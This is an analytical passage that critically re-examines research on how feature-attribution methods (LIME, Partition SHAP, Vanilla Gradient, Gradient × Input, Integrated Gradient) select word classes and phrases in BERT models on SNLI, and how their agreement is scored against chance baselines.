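The 10% figure for punctuation is similar to an older result. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (2020), Ramnath, Nema and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to BERT models that answer a question by marking a stretch of text in a passage. They scored the passage's words separately for each of the model's 12 layers and examined the five highest-scoring words. Across the layers and two datasets, SQuAD and DuoRC, 47–61% of these words were nouns or numbers, 8–14% verbs, 8–20% stop words and 5–13% punctuation. They were surprised that stop words and punctuation received about as much importance as verbs and adjectives.

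Kamp and colleagues found that Integrated Gradient selected a share of punctuation similar to the earlier study's, but about four times the 10% share of stop words that they quote from that study. They suggest that the task may be responsible. It probably plays a part, because around 80% of the answer words in these datasets are nouns or numbers, and between a quarter and nearly half of the top five words lie inside the answer.

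But the two studies also differ in how they calculate the scores. Ramnath and colleagues multiplied the averaged gradient by the input and took the Euclidean length of the result, which is never negative. The Kamp studies used signed sums. Vanilla Gradient, the only method in the 2024 comparison whose scores are never negative, selects 14% stop words, well within the range Ramnath and colleagues report. Taking magnitudes may therefore reduce the number of stop words whatever the task. It would not explain the punctuation, because Vanilla Gradient selects almost none.

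The word-class shares also depend on how selective the comparison is. Five words are the top 2–5% of a SQuAD passage of 100–300 words, whereas four tokens are about the top 16% of an SNLI pair. As k grows, any method has to include more of the ordinary words around the important ones, so its shares move towards those of the whole text.

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the word classes of the selected words with those of the whole text. They trained several models, including BERT, an LSTM with attention and two older types that don't use neural networks, to detect positive reviews and fake ones. For each model, they compared its built-in measure of importance, such as attention weights, with LIME and SHAP. The classes selected depended on the task and the model. Adjectives mattered more for sentiment than for deception, and the LSTM gave great weight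 to nouns when detecting fake reviews. In all cases, determiners were rarer among the important words than in the whole text.

Lai and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP usually select word classes in proportions closer to those of the whole text than built-in measures do, with some exceptions for the LSTM and BERT. In one restaurant review, a linear model's own weights rank "sauce", "seating" and "park" among the ten most important words. LIME, explaining the same model, replaces these with words such as "the", "and" and "you". Kamp and colleagues therefore slightly overstate when they write that this study did not explore the preferences of different attribution methods. However, the study doesn't compare gradient methods with each other or break down which classes LIME and SHAP each favour.

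Work since 2025 mostly finds that nouns dominate, though each study uses its own measure of importance:

- *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) tested seven short instructions, such as a request to think step by step, on several language models. Nouns made up 47–66% of the significant words, and base-form verbs came second.
- *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) found that nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to a model's numerical summary of a sentence, and punctuation far less.
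- *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) found that function words, such as prepositions and determiners, scored near the bottom in three language models. Interjections scored highest.

These results look more like the selections of Vanilla Gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP than those of the signed gradient methods. This is weak evidence for the first three methods, because the models and tasks differ and none of the three results compares all six methods. Punctuation contributes little to sentence representations but has a large influence in prompts, so there is no general rule for judging how a method treats it.

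### Similar word classes and agreement

In the 2023 study, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with each other most. Every pair that included Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradient was in the group with the lowest agreement, and the remaining pairs were in between. Kamp and colleagues connect this with word classes, reporting that the methods that agree more with other methods and with humans also select similar kinds of words. The abstract on the ACL Anthology's page *Jonathan Kamp* also includes a causal claim, missing from the abstract in the paper itself, that similar preferences "consequently affect agreement".

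Different word-class preferences force some disagreement. Of its four tokens, Vanilla Gradient selects an average of 3.4 that are neither stop words nor punctuation, while Gradient × Input selects 2.0. On average, at least 1.4 of Vanilla Gradient's tokens therefore can't appear in the other selection. The actual difference is larger, because Gradient × Input scores at most 0.60 with any other method on agreement@k, which runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical selections. At k = 4, it therefore shares at most about 1.3 tokens with Vanilla Gradient, and at least 2.7 differ. The shares of stop words and punctuation make only about half of that difference unavoidable.

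Two methods with similar word-class preferences don't necessarily select the same tokens. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient have nearly the same shares in every class, yet they are among the pairs that agree least. In the bicycle example, one method could select "people" and "bicycles" in the premise while another selects the same two words in the hypothesis. Their word classes would match perfectly, but their overlap would be zero.

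Token-level agreement can also cause similar word-class preferences. Two methods that select the same tokens necessarily select the same word classes, so high agreement between LIME and Partition SHAP would produce similar shares even if neither method responded to word class. Noise could also affect both preferences and agreement. A method with noisy scores will select word classes in roughly the proportions of the text and will agree poorly with every other method, including another noisy one. This fits Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient better than the idea that shared preferences raise agreement.

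Six methods, several of which share much of their mathematics, are too few to separate these explanations by correlation. A more direct test would replace each selected token with a random token of the same class from the same input, then measure agreement again. Any agreement above the level for fully random selection would be the part that word-class preferences can produce without agreement about particular words.

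## Noun or determiner: how two methods divide the same noun phrase

Vanilla Gradient selects the most nouns of the six methods, and Gradient × Input the fewest. These totals cover whole inputs, so they don't show whether the two methods select different phrases or different words within the same phrase. To find out, Kamp and colleagues divided each SNLI pair into short phrases and compared the two methods within each phrase.

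### Cutting a sentence into spans

They used a chunker from Flair, a software library for labelling text. A chunker divides a sentence into short phrases that don't overlap. Flair's standard English chunker was trained on data from a 2000 competition. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz, 2000) gives the rules for where a chunk begins and ends. Roughly, a chunk consists of the head of a phrase and the words of that phrase that come before it. A noun chunk can therefore contain determiners and adjectives, but nothing that follows the noun. A preposition usually forms a chunk of its own.

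Under these rules, the premise "People on bicycles waiting at an intersection." has seven spans:

People / on / bicycles / waiting / at / an intersection / .

Only the span "an intersection" has more than one word. The full stop counts as a span because the chunker ignores punctuation and Kamp and colleagues made each punctuation mark a separate span.

The average SNLI pair has 24.4 tokens and 15.3 spans, or 1.6 tokens per span. The ratio of spans to tokens ranges from 0.23 to 1. At 1, every span is a single token, and comparing spans is the same as comparing tokens.

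These spans are often smaller than what a reader would call a phrase. In the 2023 study, Kamp and colleagues gave "a man in a suit" as an example of one important part of a sentence, but the chunker would split it into "a man", "in" and "a suit". It would also split "the man's hat" into "the man" and "'s hat". A few words belong to no chunk, including "and" in ordinary lists and "not" after a main verb such as "is". The 2024 paper explains how it handles punctuation, but not how it handles these words. How it treats "not" could matter for this task, because negation can turn an entailment into a contradiction.

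A full parse tree would keep "a man in a suit" together, but its phrases are nested. The word "suit" belongs to "a suit", "in a suit", "a man in a suit" and the whole sentence, so a researcher would have to decide which of these counts as selected when a method selects "suit". If the researcher chose the whole sentence, any two methods would agree. Chunks avoid this problem because each token belongs to exactly one span, so the selected tokens determine the selected spans.

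*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) uses a parse tree to combine token scores into scores for larger and larger phrases. Kamp and colleagues doubt that combining scores makes sense when one method may consistently favour modifiers over heads. They instead call a span targeted if it contains at least one of the top-k tokens.

But this rule also combines scores, since a span meets the condition exactly when its highest-scoring token is in the top k. Unlike in a sum, a negative score can't cancel a positive one. If a noun scores −3 and its determiner scores 1, the sum is −2, but the phrase still counts as targeted if the determiner is in the top four.

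On the competition's data, Flair's chunker reaches an F1 score of 96.48, compared with 93.48 for the best system in 2000. That data comes from Wall Street Journal articles, whereas SNLI premises are often short descriptions without a complete verb. Kamp and colleagues don't report the chunker's accuracy on SNLI, but phrases such as "the ships" are among the easiest to recognize, so errors probably have little effect on the counts that follow.

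### The determiner–noun count

Kamp and colleagues examined noun phrases of at least two tokens that both Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input targeted at k = 4. They also required LIME and Partition SHAP, which agree closely with each other, to target the same phrase. Of the two-token phrases that met these conditions, 73% consisted of a determiner and a noun. There were 1,963 of them.

Vanilla Gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of these 1,963 phrases (99%). Gradient × Input selected the determiner in 899 of those 1,951 (46%). Across all 1,963 phrases, Vanilla Gradient selected 57% of the tokens and Gradient × Input selected 60%.

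The last two figures show how often each method selected both words. The comparison includes only phrases in which each method selected at least one of the two tokens, so neither share could be below 50%. A share of 60% means an average of 1.2 tokens per phrase, so the method selected both words in 20% of phrases and one word in the rest. The same calculation for Vanilla Gradient gives both words in 14% of phrases.

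Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two methods show "systematic, alternating differences" within phrases. They add that the choice between determiner and noun is usually exclusive, which they think strengthens the claim.

### What a method without a preference would select

A suitable comparison is a method that selects as many tokens as Gradient × Input but has no preference between the noun and the determiner. It would select both in 20% of phrases, the noun alone in 40% and the determiner alone in 40%. It would therefore select the determiner in 60% of phrases.

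Whether 46% is higher or lower than expected depends on which phrases make up the 899. If they are all the phrases in which Gradient × Input selected the determiner, with or without the noun, a method with no word-class preference would reach 60%, so Gradient × Input selected the determiner less often than expected. If they are only the phrases in which it selected the determiner alone, the expected figure is 40%, and it did so somewhat more often than expected.

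The table shows the shares implied by each reading. The last row is for four tokens drawn at random from a 24-token input, counting only phrases that contain at least one of them.

| | Noun alone | Determiner alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 85% | 1% | 14% |
| Gradient × Input, if the 899 include phrases with both words | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| Gradient × Input, if the 899 are determiners alone | 34% | 46% | 20% |
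| No preference, same number of tokens as Gradient × Input | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Four random tokens out of 24 | 46.5% | 46.5% | 7% |

The paper's wording fits either reading, but the count for Vanilla Gradient supports the first. Vanilla Gradient selected both words in 14% of phrases, so it can have selected the noun alone in at most 86%. The reported 99% must therefore include phrases in which it also selected the determiner. If Kamp and colleagues counted determiners for Gradient × Input in the same way, the 899 determiners include those from phrases in which it selected both words. In that case, Gradient × Input selected the noun in 74% of phrases and the determiner in 46%, a much weaker preference for nouns than Vanilla Gradient's.

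On the second reading, Gradient × Input has a modest preference for determiners. It selected the determiner alone in 46% of phrases and the noun alone in 34%. With almost 2,000 phrases, that gap is too large to be sampling noise, but choosing four tokens at random would also select the determiner alone in about 46% of phrases.

Both readings support the claim that Vanilla Gradient almost always selects the noun in these phrases and that Gradient × Input does not share that preference. The counts don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that Gradient × Input consistently prefers determiners.

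The word "alternating" is also too strong. It suggests that the two methods swap, with one selecting the determiner when the other selects the noun. Vanilla Gradient left out the noun in only 12 phrases, and the paper doesn't report what Gradient × Input selected there. Since Vanilla Gradient nearly always selects the noun, its choice can't help predict the other method's. The two methods also overlap more often than the word implies, sharing at least one word in 54% of the phrases even on the second reading.

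Each method usually selects only one of the two words, mostly because k is small. When a method selects four tokens out of 24, two of them rarely fall in the same two-word phrase. For n tokens and k = 4, a random selection includes both words in 3 / (2n − 5) of the phrases from which it includes at least one. That is 7% for 24 tokens and 16% for 12. The two methods selected both words in 14% and 20% of phrases, so at the average input length they did so more often than a random selection would.

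### Which phrases entered the comparison

A phrase was included only if all four methods targeted it, so the 1,963 phrases provide no evidence that methods agree on phrases. Testing that would require a comparison over whole inputs. The phrases show which word each method selected, given that it selected something in the phrase. To learn how often Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input target the same phrase, one would need to take every determiner–noun phrase in which Vanilla Gradient selected the noun and count how many Gradient × Input also targeted.

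The 1,963 included phrases are probably less than a fifth of all the determiner–noun phrases in the test set, which has 9,824 pairs, many with more than one such phrase.

The condition on LIME and Partition SHAP may also favour nouns. Only about a fifth of the tokens these two methods select are stop words, a class that includes common determiners. When they target a phrase such as "the ships", they probably select "ships". The comparison would then consist mostly of phrases whose noun has a clear effect on the model's output, and any method that detects such effects should select the noun. The 99% for Vanilla Gradient could be lower in an unfiltered sample.

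If the noun matters in most of these phrases, Gradient × Input often misses the more important word, since it selects only the determiner in 26% or 46% of them. Counting how often LIME and Partition SHAP selected each of the two words would show whether this is right.

The filter also limits how much of the overall disagreement the count can explain. Vanilla Gradient selects at least 2.7 tokens per input that Gradient × Input does not, or about 26,000 over the whole test set. At most 899 of these, less than 4%, are nouns in the phrases counted here. Longer phrases and phrases that LIME or Partition SHAP missed may add more. The choice between noun and determiner is a clear example of disagreement within a phrase, but on these numbers it accounts for only a small part of the total disagreement.

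The comparison also does not separate word class from position. In a determiner–noun phrase, the determiner always comes first, so a method that favours the second of two neighbouring tokens would appear to favour nouns. The other 27% of two-token noun phrases, which contain a noun and a different modifier, such as an adjective, could help. If Gradient × Input selected the modifier just as often in those phrases, its behaviour would have little to do with determiners specifically.

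In 2025, Kamp and colleagues separated the effects of word class and position by placing "table", "the" and full stops in random order and giving the texts random labels. They measured how unevenly the top rank in the attribution profiles was divided among the three tokens, with 0 meaning an even split. On BERT, Gradient × Input scored 0.02 and Vanilla Gradient 0.04, so neither had much of a preference. On ModernBERT, they scored 0.16 and 0.30. However, nouns were no help in predicting the random labels, whereas they do help a model predict the labels in SNLI.

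### How random signs could remove a preference for nouns

Gradient × Input scores can be negative, unlike Vanilla Gradient scores. The sign alone could make a method lose a preference for nouns.

Suppose that the noun in a phrase always has a score of size 3 and the determiner a score of size 1. An unsigned method gives them 3 and 1, so the noun always ranks first. A signed method gives each score a plus or a minus at random, which leads to four equally likely cases:

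| Noun | Determiner | Higher-ranked word in the signed method |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | noun |
| +3 | −1 | noun |
| −3 | +1 | determiner |
| −3 | −1 | determiner, but both scores are negative |

In the fourth case, the method would rarely select a token from the phrase, because other tokens in the input usually have higher scores, so most of these phrases are excluded from the comparison. In one of the three remaining cases, only the determiner has a positive score. The signed method would therefore select the determiner alone in a third of the phrases, although the noun's score is always three times as large in magnitude. Without this exclusion, the share would be only a quarter, so some of the apparent preference for determiners comes from leaving out phrases in which the method selected nothing.

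The example can also match the number of tokens that Gradient × Input selected. If the signed method selects both words in 60% of the phrases where both scores are positive, it selects both in 20% of all the compared phrases, the noun alone in 47%, and the determiner alone in 33%. These shares lie between those from the two readings of the 899.

On the first reading, the determiner stands alone in 26% of phrases. The example reproduces this if the noun's score is positive 59% of the time instead of half the time, so the sign carries only a little information. The second reading is harder to explain this way, because 46% is well above a third. Nouns would have to score negative in 63% of cases, and such a preference is no longer random.

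The assumptions favor the explanation. A determiner with a score of 1 enters the top four only if few other tokens in the input score higher. If 1 is often too low, the determiner appears there alone in fewer than a third of the phrases. Real signs are also unlikely to be completely random, since Gradient × Input clearly beat random order in Ali and colleagues' tests.

Gradient × Input could also lose the preference for nouns for a reason unrelated to sign. Multiplying by the embedding can bring a noun's score close to zero even when its gradient is large, so that a determiner with a smaller gradient outranks it. Random signs are therefore a possible but unestablished cause of the split.

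The existing attribution profiles would be enough to tell the two explanations apart. The test would compare the absolute Gradient × Input scores of the noun and the determiner in each of the 1,963 phrases. If the noun's score is larger in nearly all of them, the sign accounts for most of the difference between the methods. If it is larger in only about half, multiplying the gradient by the embedding removes the preference for nouns before the sign affects the ranking.

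## How agreement is scored and how many tokens are compared

When two methods select different tokens, such as "the" and "ships", the drop in their agreement over the whole input depends on the formula used to score it and on how many tokens each method selects. Kamp and colleagues proposed a formula called agreement@k in 2023 and used it again in their 2024 study of phrases.

### From two selections to one score

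The calculation has four steps:

1. For each method, select the k tokens with the highest signed scores.
2. Give each token a relevance, which is the share of the compared methods that selected it.
3. Add up the relevances and divide by the number of tokens that at least one method selected.
4. Average the result over all inputs.

Step 3 excludes tokens that no method selected. Counting them would make agreement look much higher. For example, if two methods each selected four of 24 tokens with no overlap, they would appear to agree on two-thirds of the input, because neither selected the other 16.

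For two methods, the formula reduces to a standard measure of overlap. Let s be the number of tokens that both methods selected and u the number that at least one of them selected. Each shared token has a relevance of 1, and each of the other u − s tokens has a relevance of 1/2. The relevances add up to

s + (u − s)/2 = (u + s)/2

and dividing by u gives

agreement@k = (1 + s/u)/2 = (1 + J)/2

where J = s/u is the Jaccard index, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens selected by either method. J runs from 0 to 1, so agreement@k runs from 0.5 to 1. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the methods have no selected token in common.

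At k = 4, sharing zero, one, two, three or four tokens gives scores of 0.50, 0.57, 0.67, 0.80 and 1. Each additional shared token raises the score by more than the previous one, and the fourth adds almost three times as much as the first. An average score over many inputs therefore gives only an upper limit on the average number of shared tokens.

The minimum score is lower when the comparison includes more methods. In the shipyard example, six methods made 24 selections that covered 12 tokens. The relevances add up to 24/6 = 4, and the score is 4/12 = 0.33. This can't be compared with a score for two methods, which can't be as low as 0.33.

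Agreement@k is also easy to confuse with the feature agreement of Krishna and colleagues, which is the number of shared features divided by k. They report a feature agreement of 0.61 between Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input, which corresponds to an agreement@k of at least 0.72. An agreement@k of 0.61 means much less overlap. J is then 0.22, and the two selections share about 36% of their tokens if they are the same size.

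Other researchers report the Jaccard distance, 1 − J. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain the same loan application twice with the same trained model. The two lists of the top three features had nothing in common, so the distance is 1 and agreement@3 would be 0.5. Only the random sampling inside SHAP changed. Two methods can therefore score low partly because a method doesn't reproduce its own results.

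### One sentence, two selections

Suppose two methods each select four tokens from "A man in a suit greets a lady". Method A selects the three nouns and the verb, and method B selects the three determiners and the verb.

| Token | Method A | Method B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | selected | 0.5 |
| man | selected | | 0.5 |
| in | | | 0 |
| a | | selected | 0.5 |
| suit | selected | | 0.5 |
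| greets | selected | selected | 1 |
| a | | selected | 0.5 |
| lady | selected | | 0.5 |

The relevances of the seven tokens that at least one method selected add up to 4, so the score is 4/7 = 0.57. The formula with J gives the same result. The methods share one of the seven tokens, so J = 1/7 and (1 + 1/7)/2 = 0.57.

A chunker would divide the sentence into "A man", "in", "a suit", "greets" and "a lady". Both methods select at least one token from every phrase except "in", so their agreement would be 1 if the formula counted phrases instead of tokens.

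Two random selections of four tokens out of eight would share two tokens on average and score 0.68. The two methods score lower, even though they point to the same parts of the sentence, because opposite word-class preferences can push token agreement below chance. The perfect score for phrases also needs to be compared with chance, since four random tokens would fall in 3.4 of the five phrases on average.

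*MCIR* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for features that depend on each other, addresses a similar problem. It uses a Jaccard score to compare the exact features and, when some features are interchangeable, also reports a second score for groups of features. In the example above, a reader who saw both 0.57 and 1 would know that the methods agree on the phrases but differ on the words.

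### Why the value of k matters

Two random selections of k tokens from an input of n tokens share k²/n tokens on average, or a fraction k/n of each selection. This overlap rises with k, and when k equals n, both methods select every token and agree perfectly. For an input of 24 tokens, random selections have an agreement score of about 0.55 at k = 4, 0.60 at k = 8 and 0.67 at k = 12.

The same k also gives higher agreement on shorter inputs. Four tokens are a sixth of a 24-token input but half of the example sentence, which is why chance agreement on that sentence is 0.68. Kamp and colleagues call this sentence length bias. Because of it, an average over a test set combines scores that mean different things depending on input length.

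Real methods show the same rise. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarization, found that feature agreement increased smoothly with k for every pair of methods. Attention and DeepLIFT agreed most, reaching 0.75 on one collection of news articles and 0.60 at k = 11 on another with longer articles. But in Krishna and colleagues' tests on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, agreement fell as k grew when a feature had to hold the same rank in both lists to count.

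Researchers have chosen k in different ways. Bastings and colleagues used one or two tokens because they were looking for planted cues, while Krishna and colleagues used a quarter of the average text length. Others have used 10% of each input's length. A rule based on length alone does not take the scores into account. If five tokens score 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 and all the others score below 0.02, k = 4 leaves out a token that is almost as important as the fourth. If only two tokens score above 0.02, k = 4 includes two that hardly matter.

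A fixed cut-off, such as selecting every token with a score above 0.1, takes the scores into account. But Kamp and colleagues point out that scores tend to be smaller in longer inputs, so fewer tokens pass the cut-off even if the longer text has just as many important words.

### Agreement at fixed k

The 2023 study compared all 15 pairs of its six methods at several values of k. The pairs fell into three groups. LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, the nine pairs that included Gradient × Input or plain Integrated Gradient agreed least, and the other five pairs were in between.

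Agreement rose with k for the method pairs with low and middle agreement. Agreement by chance also rises with k, so this doesn't show that the methods agree better about their less important tokens. The lead of the LIME and Partition SHAP pair is more informative because it is largest at small k, where chance contributes least.

LIME, Partition SHAP and Vanilla Gradient also agreed more with the human annotators than most of the other gradient methods did. According to Kamp and colleagues, Attanasio and colleagues found in 2022 that methods that alter the input, such as LIME, match human preferences better than gradient methods do, while Atanasova and colleagues had found the reverse in 2020. The studies used different models, tasks and values of k, any of which could change the ranking of methods.

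The low agreement between Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input also conflicts with Krishna and colleagues' result. The pair scores at least 0.72 on agreement@k in their study, whereas no pair with Gradient × Input exceeds 0.60 in the Kamp studies at k = 4. The choice of k explains little of this gap, because random selections would score about 0.57 with a quarter of the tokens and 0.55 with four tokens out of 24.

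A likelier reason is that Krishna and colleagues ranked features by magnitude. Vanilla Gradient scores are never negative, so ignoring the sign of Gradient × Input scores removes one cause of disagreement between the two methods. The studies also used different models and tasks, so ranking by magnitude may explain only part of the gap.

### Letting the profile determine k

To avoid choosing one k for all inputs, Kamp and colleagues adapted a technique for detecting events in time series. They treat the attribution profile as a sequence and count its peaks. A token is a peak if its score is

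- higher than the scores of both neighbouring tokens, and
- higher than the mean of all scores in the profile.

The method selects the peaks, and their number is its k for that input. This dynamic k can differ between inputs and between methods.

Suppose a method gives the tokens of "A man in a suit greets a lady." the scores 1, 6, 1, 1, 5, 4, 1, 6 and 0, with the last score for the full stop. The mean is 2.8. The peaks are "man", "suit" and "lady", so k is 3. The verb "greets" scores above the mean but isn't a peak, because "suit" next to it scores higher.

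The neighbour rule is meant to stop a method from selecting several tokens that belong to the same signal, but it doesn't use phrase boundaries. In the example, it excludes "greets", which is a phrase of its own. In "a red shirt", it would select both "a" and "shirt" if "red" had the lowest score of the three, even though they belong to the same phrase. Dynamic k spreads the selected tokens across the input, usually but not always across different phrases.

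In 2024, Kamp and colleagues tested other thresholds in place of the mean but kept the neighbour rule the same. The table gives the average k for three of these thresholds.

| Method | Above the mean | Above the mean of positive scores | Above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.54 | 3.34 | 6.19 |
| LIME | 5.34 | 3.56 | 7.13 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 4.58 | 4.58 | 6.20 |
| Gradient × Input | 6.83 | 3.51 | 7.08 |
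| Integrated Gradient | 7.30 | 3.47 | 7.41 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 5.68 | 3.83 | 6.83 |

### Does dynamic k improve agreement?

The 2023 paper concludes that dynamic k "consolidates" the disagreement between methods, especially for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient. Token-level agreement for pairs that include either method rose by only 0.00 to 0.02 compared with k = 4. The gains were larger over smaller fixed values of k, and there was no gain over values above 5.

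Even the small gains may be due to chance overlap. With the mean as the threshold, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient select about seven tokens instead of four, and larger selections overlap more by chance. At an average input length of 24.4 tokens, random selections of the sizes in the table would raise agreement by about 0.02 for Gradient × Input with Vanilla Gradient, and by about 0.04 for Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradient. The observed gains are no larger than this, so they are not evidence that peaks identify important tokens better than the top four.

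Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that agreement becomes easier when methods select more tokens, and this is one reason why they looked for a stricter threshold. (They found larger gains when they compared phrases, where chance overlap is also higher.)

Dynamic k also keeps two methods from reaching a score of 1 when they select different numbers of tokens, whereas a score of 1 is always possible with a fixed k. If one method selects four tokens and another selects the same four plus three more, J is 4/7 and agreement is 0.79. A score with dynamic k therefore reflects disagreement about both which tokens matter and how many do.

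### The later threshold

The 2024 study recommends the mean of the positive scores as the threshold. Negative scores lower the ordinary mean, sometimes below zero, so a token with a negative score can count as a peak if its neighbours score lower. If the profile contains any positive scores, the new threshold is positive and excludes such tokens.

Kamp and colleagues wanted a threshold that gave a k close to the human average of four and agreement between methods above a shuffled baseline. Of the 12 thresholds they tried, the mean of the positive scores came closest to the human figures.

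However, closeness to the human average is weak evidence. In an input of 24.4 tokens, random scores from a normal distribution centred on zero would have about 4.2 peaks above the mean of the positive scores. A method that used no information about the model would meet the first criterion almost perfectly. The criterion helps keep explanations short, but it can't show that the selected tokens are important.

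### How many peaks would noise produce?

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient have the most peaks above the ordinary mean and also agree least with the other methods, possibly because their scores are largely noise. Comparing their peak counts with the number expected in a random profile gives a rough check of this.

Assume that all scores are independent draws from one continuous, symmetric distribution, and that the profile's mean is close to the centre of that distribution. Take any token and its two neighbours:

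- Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest score, so the middle token does in 1/3 of cases.
- The highest of the three is above the mean unless all three are below it. This happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the highest is above the mean in 7/8 of cases.

The size of the highest score doesn't depend on which of the three tokens has it, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The middle token is a peak with probability 1/3 × 7/8 = 7/24, or about 29%.

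The expected number of peaks depends on input length, and the two papers give different averages for it. In 2023, Kamp and colleagues reported an average of 21 tokens, with a range of 5 to 113, for e-SNLI as a whole. In 2024, they reported an average of 24.4, with a range of 6 to 73, for the data they analysed. They also used the 2024 average to calculate that four tokens are 16% of an input; the 2023 average would give 19%. The peak counts in the two papers match, so they evidently come from the same inputs, and 24.4 is the better figure for this check.

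A random profile of 24.4 tokens would have 7.1 peaks on average. Gradient × Input (6.83) and Integrated Gradient (7.30) are close to this number, while Vanilla Gradient has only 4.58. The expected number could range from 6.5 to 7.3, depending on how the code treats the first and last tokens, which have one neighbour each. With 21 tokens it would be 6.1, still somewhat closer to the counts for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient than to Vanilla Gradient's.

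The assumption of symmetry matters more. Vanilla Gradient scores can't be negative, and a few very high scores may pull their mean well above the typical score. Fewer tokens would then exceed the mean, even in a random profile. If 76% of the scores were below the mean, a random profile would have 4.58 peaks.

The median avoids this problem because half of the scores are above it however they are distributed. Noise would again produce about 7.1 peaks. Gradient × Input has 7.08 and Integrated Gradient 7.41, but LIME now has 7.13. Vanilla Gradient, at 6.20, and Partition SHAP remain below the number expected from noise.

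A noise-like number of peaks does not prove that a method's scores are noise. LIME has such a count, but it agrees with Partition SHAP more than any other two methods agree, which would be very unlikely if its scores were random. LIME differs from Gradient × Input in this check in the shape of its score distribution. LIME's count falls from 7.13 to 5.34 when the mean replaces the median, which suggests that a few high scores raise its mean, while the count for Gradient × Input hardly changes.

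A count of peaks also doesn't record where they are. In the example "A man in a suit greets a lady.", the three peaks fall on the three nouns, but noise would produce nearly as many, 2.6 on average in nine tokens. English often alternates between content words and short function words, so a method that accurately scores content words higher can have as many peaks as a random profile.

Gradient × Input is unlikely to be pure noise, since it beat random order in the tests by Ali and colleagues. Plain Integrated Gradient is more likely to be noise if the Kamp studies used a release of the model code in which LayerNorm leaves rounding errors, because those errors would produce a count of about 7.30, which is the count it got.

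## Whether methods agree more on phrases than chance predicts

Kamp and colleagues argue that if two methods consistently select different words of the same phrase, it may be too strict to expect them to select the same tokens. Their 2024 study therefore also compares the phrases that methods select, and average agreement rises from 0.61 on tokens to 0.69 on phrases.

However, the score would also rise if the methods selected tokens at random. Phrase agreement is evidence that methods select tokens in the same places only if it exceeds chance by more than token agreement does.

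### Counting spans instead of tokens

Span agreement is agreement@k computed on targeted spans instead of selected tokens. A method targets a span if it selects any of the span's tokens, and each targeted span counts once. Two methods can therefore get a perfect score without selecting any of the same tokens.

At k = 4, the six methods targeted between 3.5 and 3.7 spans per input on average, and the human annotators targeted 3.3. An average input has 24.4 tokens but only 15.3 spans, so a method that selects four tokens covers 16% of the tokens and about 23% of the spans. Two selections therefore overlap more by chance when overlap is measured in spans than when it is measured in tokens.

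Differences in phrase length further increase the overlap expected by chance. A random token is three times as likely to fall in a three-token phrase as in a one-token phrase, so random selections tend to overlap on the longer phrases.

### The random baselines for k = 4

Kamp and colleagues compared their scores with chance. For tokens, they took two lists of 100 positions, marked 16 positions in each at random and computed the agreement, which averaged 0.54 over 1,000 repetitions. For spans, they marked 23 positions and got 0.57. Actual agreement was 0.07 above the baseline on tokens and 0.12 above it on spans. These differences are the paper's main numerical evidence for its claim about phrases.

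The baselines assume k = 4, but the agreement scores of 0.61 and 0.69 use dynamic k, which is the number of peaks in each attribution profile and is usually larger. Dynamic k averages 5.7 tokens across the six methods, or 23% of the input. At that percentage, the same procedure would mark 23 positions for tokens and give a token baseline of 0.57, the figure Kamp and colleagues used for spans. The span baseline would also have to rise.

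Both baselines are also slightly low for k = 4. Two random selections of four tokens from 24 have an average agreement of 0.55, not 0.54, because chance overlaps are more likely in a short input than in a list of 100 positions. The span baseline treats all spans as equally likely to be selected, but longer spans are more likely to be selected by chance. Suppose an input of 24 tokens has nine spans of one token, three of two tokens and three of three tokens. Four random tokens would include at least one token from a given one-token span 17% of the time, from a two-token span 31% and from a three-token span 44%. These differences raise chance agreement on spans from about 0.57 to 0.59.

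### How much dynamic k adds on spans

Kamp and colleagues also compared span agreement at k = 4 and at dynamic k. Dynamic k raised agreement by between 0.00 and 0.07 for pairs that include Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradient. For the other pairs and the comparisons with human annotators, agreement changed by at most 0.01 in either direction. Token agreement for the first group of pairs had risen by no more than 0.02, so dynamic k seems to work better with spans.

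Agreement rose most, by 0.07, between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient. Dynamic k spreads their selections over more of the input, raising the average number of targeted spans from 3.6 to 6.5 for Gradient × Input and from 3.7 to 6.9 for Integrated Gradient. If both methods chose that many spans at random from 15.3, their agreement would also rise by 0.07, from 0.57 to 0.64, so chance can account for the entire improvement.

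The small changes also allow an estimate of agreement at k = 4, where the paper's baselines do apply. Since nine pairs gained at most 0.07 and six gained at most 0.01, average span agreement at k = 4 was at least 0.64, which is at least 0.05 above the chance level of 0.59. Average token agreement was about 0.60, or 0.05 above chance. Relative to chance, the advantage of spans over tokens at fixed k could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.05.

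### Shuffled baselines for dynamic k

The 2024 paper has a more suitable baseline for dynamic k. Kamp and colleagues used this baseline to choose between thresholds. They randomly reordered the scores in each attribution profile, selected the peaks in the reordered profile and measured agreement with the original. The reordered profile has the same scores and mean, and two neighbours still can't both be selected as peaks. The baseline also uses the real spans, so it accounts for their unequal lengths.

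With the ordinary mean as the threshold, these shuffled baselines range from 0.56 to 0.60 on tokens (average 0.58) and from 0.64 to 0.69 on spans (average 0.66).

| | Average agreement | Baseline for k = 4 | Excess | Shuffled baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
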